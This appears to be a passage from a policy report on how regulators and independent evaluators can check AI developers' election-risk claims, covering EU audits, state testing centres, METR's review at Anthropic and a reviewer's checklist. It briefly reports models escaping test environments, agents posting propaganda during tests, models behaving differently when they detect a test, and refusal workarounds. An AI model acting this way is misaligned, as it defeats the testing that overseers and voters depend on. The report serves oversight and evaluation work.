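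None of the reported questions concerns elections. But checking an election-risk report also requires external evaluation and monitoring, so the answers could give the AI Office a basis for later questions about voting. The requests also show that the AI Office doesn't simply accept what a company chooses to publish.

The incidents have raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). This matters less for a chatbot already answering voters in the EU, because the chatbot is plainly on the market, but it could matter for an agent that posts real propaganda during a test before release.

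In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fine developers and remove models from the market.

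The letter is right that developers still produce most of the evidence. The legal power to check it already exists, so what's missing is mostly staff, skills and willingness to use that power. In June the EU appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, and the AI Office has a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The EU has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. That channel may be more useful than another expert for detecting selective reporting, because an employee who knows about four unpublished test runs can tell the AI Office to ask for them.

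### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duty to assess and reduce risks to elections. The company must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. For ChatGPT, that could include the test logs and filter records that outside researchers can't see.

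The company chooses its auditor, but the DSA limits the conflict of interest. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any for 12 months after it. Its fee can't depend on the result. It can't audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years, though after the first year it can still hope to be rehired for nine more.

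Each audit ends in a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or to justify not following them. The Commission can use a negative opinion as evidence, but the opinion doesn't by itself stop the company from offering the service.

Timing is the main weakness for elections. OpenAI's duties for ChatGPT begin in January 2027. If the timetable for the first designated platforms applies, the first audit is due about a year later. OpenAI must send its risk assessment to the Commission on completion, but need not publish it until three months after receiving the audit report. The public might therefore have to wait until spring 2028 to read how OpenAI assessed risks to France's April 2027 presidential election, with confidential passages removed.

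Under the DSA, researchers approved by national authorities can also request data from very large services to study systemic risks, including risks to elections. These researchers don't work for the company and can ask questions that its auditor didn't. But an application made after somebody notices a problem is unlikely to produce data before polling day, so researchers should apply before a campaign begins.

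### California's "trust but verify" approach

California relies more heavily on what developers disclose. Its approach dates from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed to "trust but verify". A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), examines how the state is putting that into practice. Because developers have most of the technical knowledge, they design their own methods for managing risk and publish the evidence. Government bodies then check their claims.

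This division makes sense while nobody knows which tests work best. A fixed list of election questions written into law in 2024 would not cover most of what agents can do now. But developers are already publishing, while California has until 2028 to certify the organisations that could check them. The Carnegie report finds that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation system.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases because the law lacks a robust requirement for outside verification. Developers can also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security (FPF's *California’s SB 53*). Stronger verification would leave ordinary election risks unchecked, since the law covers only catastrophic risks.

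The contributors to the Carnegie report show how closely connected people in this field are. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports of safety incidents. The report discloses these moves, and they don't show that its conclusions are biased, but they leave states with fewer experienced evaluators who have no ties to a developer.

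### New York's testing centre

On 10 November 2026 New York launched the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Governor Kathy Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". The center will bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced models independently, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). They will use Empire AI, a $500 million computing project with public and private funding.

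The researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they produce dangerous results, among other questions (CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). Tests of whether people can manipulate a chatbot can also help with the separate question of whether the chatbot could manipulate voters, because a method that gets round a model's refusals could also get it to write the forged postal service memo.

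The centre's ability to assess election risks will depend on its access to the models. It can run any model whose weights are public on its own computers, remove the refusals and see what a propagandist would get. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the centre could repeat the voting questions through an API, but it would need the developer's help to see the test logs. A developer would also find it harder to influence university researchers than an auditor it hires, although the centre depends on a state government whose governor stands for election.

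### The independence of federal testers

The US government has its own testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The AP also reported that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

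Without published research, outsiders can't compare the centre's findings with its methods or notice if the findings begin to favour one company. An informal reporting line doesn't prove that anyone has changed a test result, and the White House has legitimate reasons to want quick information about models that can hack.

Secret tests of political content would be even riskier if the government body running them had an informal line to the White House, because the president's office could see the results before anyone else. A government body that tests for election risks should therefore publish its questions and results, and its head should serve a fixed term that doesn't end when the government changes.

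### Inside access and redaction at Anthropic

In 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic to examine how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. This work shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot from inside a company, though the public may see little of it. The same difficulties would arise in an election review.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

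Access to Anthropic's private risk report changed what METR could conclude. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two but thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

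The distinction mattered because a factor of two was an early warning threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out how uncertain that estimate was.

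An election-risk report could mislead in the same way. If graders found nine bad answers in 1,000, the developer could truthfully report a failure rate of "less than 1%". But the 95% interval would run from about 0.4% to 1.7%, or roughly 17,000 to 71,000 bad answers over the six weeks in the example. If the developer had promised not to release a chatbot with a failure rate above 1%, the public would need the interval to see how uncertain it was that the chatbot met that limit.

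Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

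Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. That is better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR had different interests and disclosed the limits. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

Redaction is easier to limit in an election review. A developer can reasonably withhold a prompt that defeats its filters, because publishing it would help propagandists, but it has no comparable reason to withhold the number of wrong answers in each language. The contract should set these limits before the evaluator starts, since an evaluator weeks into the work is in a poor position to refuse new conditions.

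### Secret questions, short deadlines and too few people

Evaluators have to keep some questions secret so that developers can't train a model to pass the test. But secrecy also prevents other researchers from repeating the test. One compromise is to publish half the questions with the results, keep the rest for the next test, and let a second evaluator inspect the secret half. For elections, the evaluator can publish all the questions after polling day, because many of the dates and candidates in them will no longer be current.

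Encryption may reduce the conflict between keeping an evaluator's questions secret and keeping a developer's model weights secret. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* that on 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind launched a pilot that encrypted both the questions and the weights before they entered a secure computing environment. Neither side could see what the other had supplied, and both had to approve what came out. An electoral authority could use such a system to test a chatbot before launch without revealing its questions. But the pilot tested only a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and ran on Google's own cloud service. Such a test also doesn't establish that the company will release the same weights that were tested.

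Short deadlines limit what an evaluator can test. One person with five working days could put 1,000 voting questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, but grading the answers at three minutes each would take 50 hours. A persuasion experiment with a one-month follow-up would be impossible. With so little time, the evaluator should publish a narrower finding, such as the error rate for postal voting in two languages, and list what it didn't test.

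Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so even a complete and honest test can misrepresent their ordinary behaviour.

The number of evaluators also limits how much can be checked. METR spent about 27 person-weeks examining one question at Anthropic. An election review also needs other skills, including knowledge of electoral law and fluency in each official language. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. Such standards would help a government decide which evaluators to trust, but wouldn't by themselves supply more people with the necessary skills, such as the ability to grade answers written in Latvian about postal voting.

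### A reviewer's checklist

Suppose the country in the running example is in the EU, and its electoral authority receives the developer's report on the day the chatbot launches, six weeks before the vote. The authority gives the report to one reviewer, who has only an ordinary account. The last column shows what the reviewer could verify today.

| What to check | What to look for in the example | Can the reviewer verify it? |
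|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Voting errors, forged images, persuasion, bias, agents, and false claims after polls close | Yes, by reading it |
| Answer key | The rule that postal voters can't vote in person, with a source and date | Yes, against electoral law |
| Choice of questions | Wording that real voters use, in every official language | Partly; popular searches help, but the developer holds the usage logs |
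| Reported answers | Saved answers to all 1,000 questions, with the model version and settings | Partly, by asking again; the originals are in the logs |
| Complete results | Every test run, including failed and abandoned ones | No; the AI Office could demand the logs |
| Uncertainty | Number of trials, intervals and separate results for each language | Yes, if the report gives the counts |
| Persuasion | A neutral comparison group and the share of false claims | Only the design; repeating the experiment needs about 1,000 people |
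| Estimated harm | Separate figures for reach, lasting effect and marginal effect | Only the arithmetic; nobody knows the reach on launch day |
| Released model | Matching hashes, and the same instructions and search settings | No, unless the developer publishes the weights |
| Refusals and links | The forged memo refused, satire allowed, and the right official link shown | Yes, in the live product |
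| Filters and bans | The 42,000 legitimate requests blocked, and the time taken to ban an account | No; the developer holds the records |
| Outside evaluation | Who chose and paid the evaluator, what it could see and what the developer could redact | Only if the report or the evaluator discloses it |

If nobody outside the company can check an item, the reviewer should mark it "unverified" rather than passed or failed. If the chatbot falls under the AI Act's rules for systemic risk, the authority can send those items to the AI Office and suggest what to request. The authority should name specific records, such as the dates and results of every run of the voting test, because a general request for "safety information" is likely to get a general answer.

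The reviewer's most useful first-day check is to ask the chatbot 100 voting questions, chosen the same way as the developer's. Suppose the developer's report claims no bad answers in 1,000, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of finding three or more bad answers in 100 is about 0.4%, so finding three would be strong evidence that the report is wrong, or that the chatbot or the voting rules have changed since the test. Finding none would establish much less, because it is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, or about 126,000 bad answers by polling day. If the reviewer finds three, the next step is to send them to the developer, ask for its saved answers to the closest questions in its own test, and publish a correction for voters without waiting for the reply.
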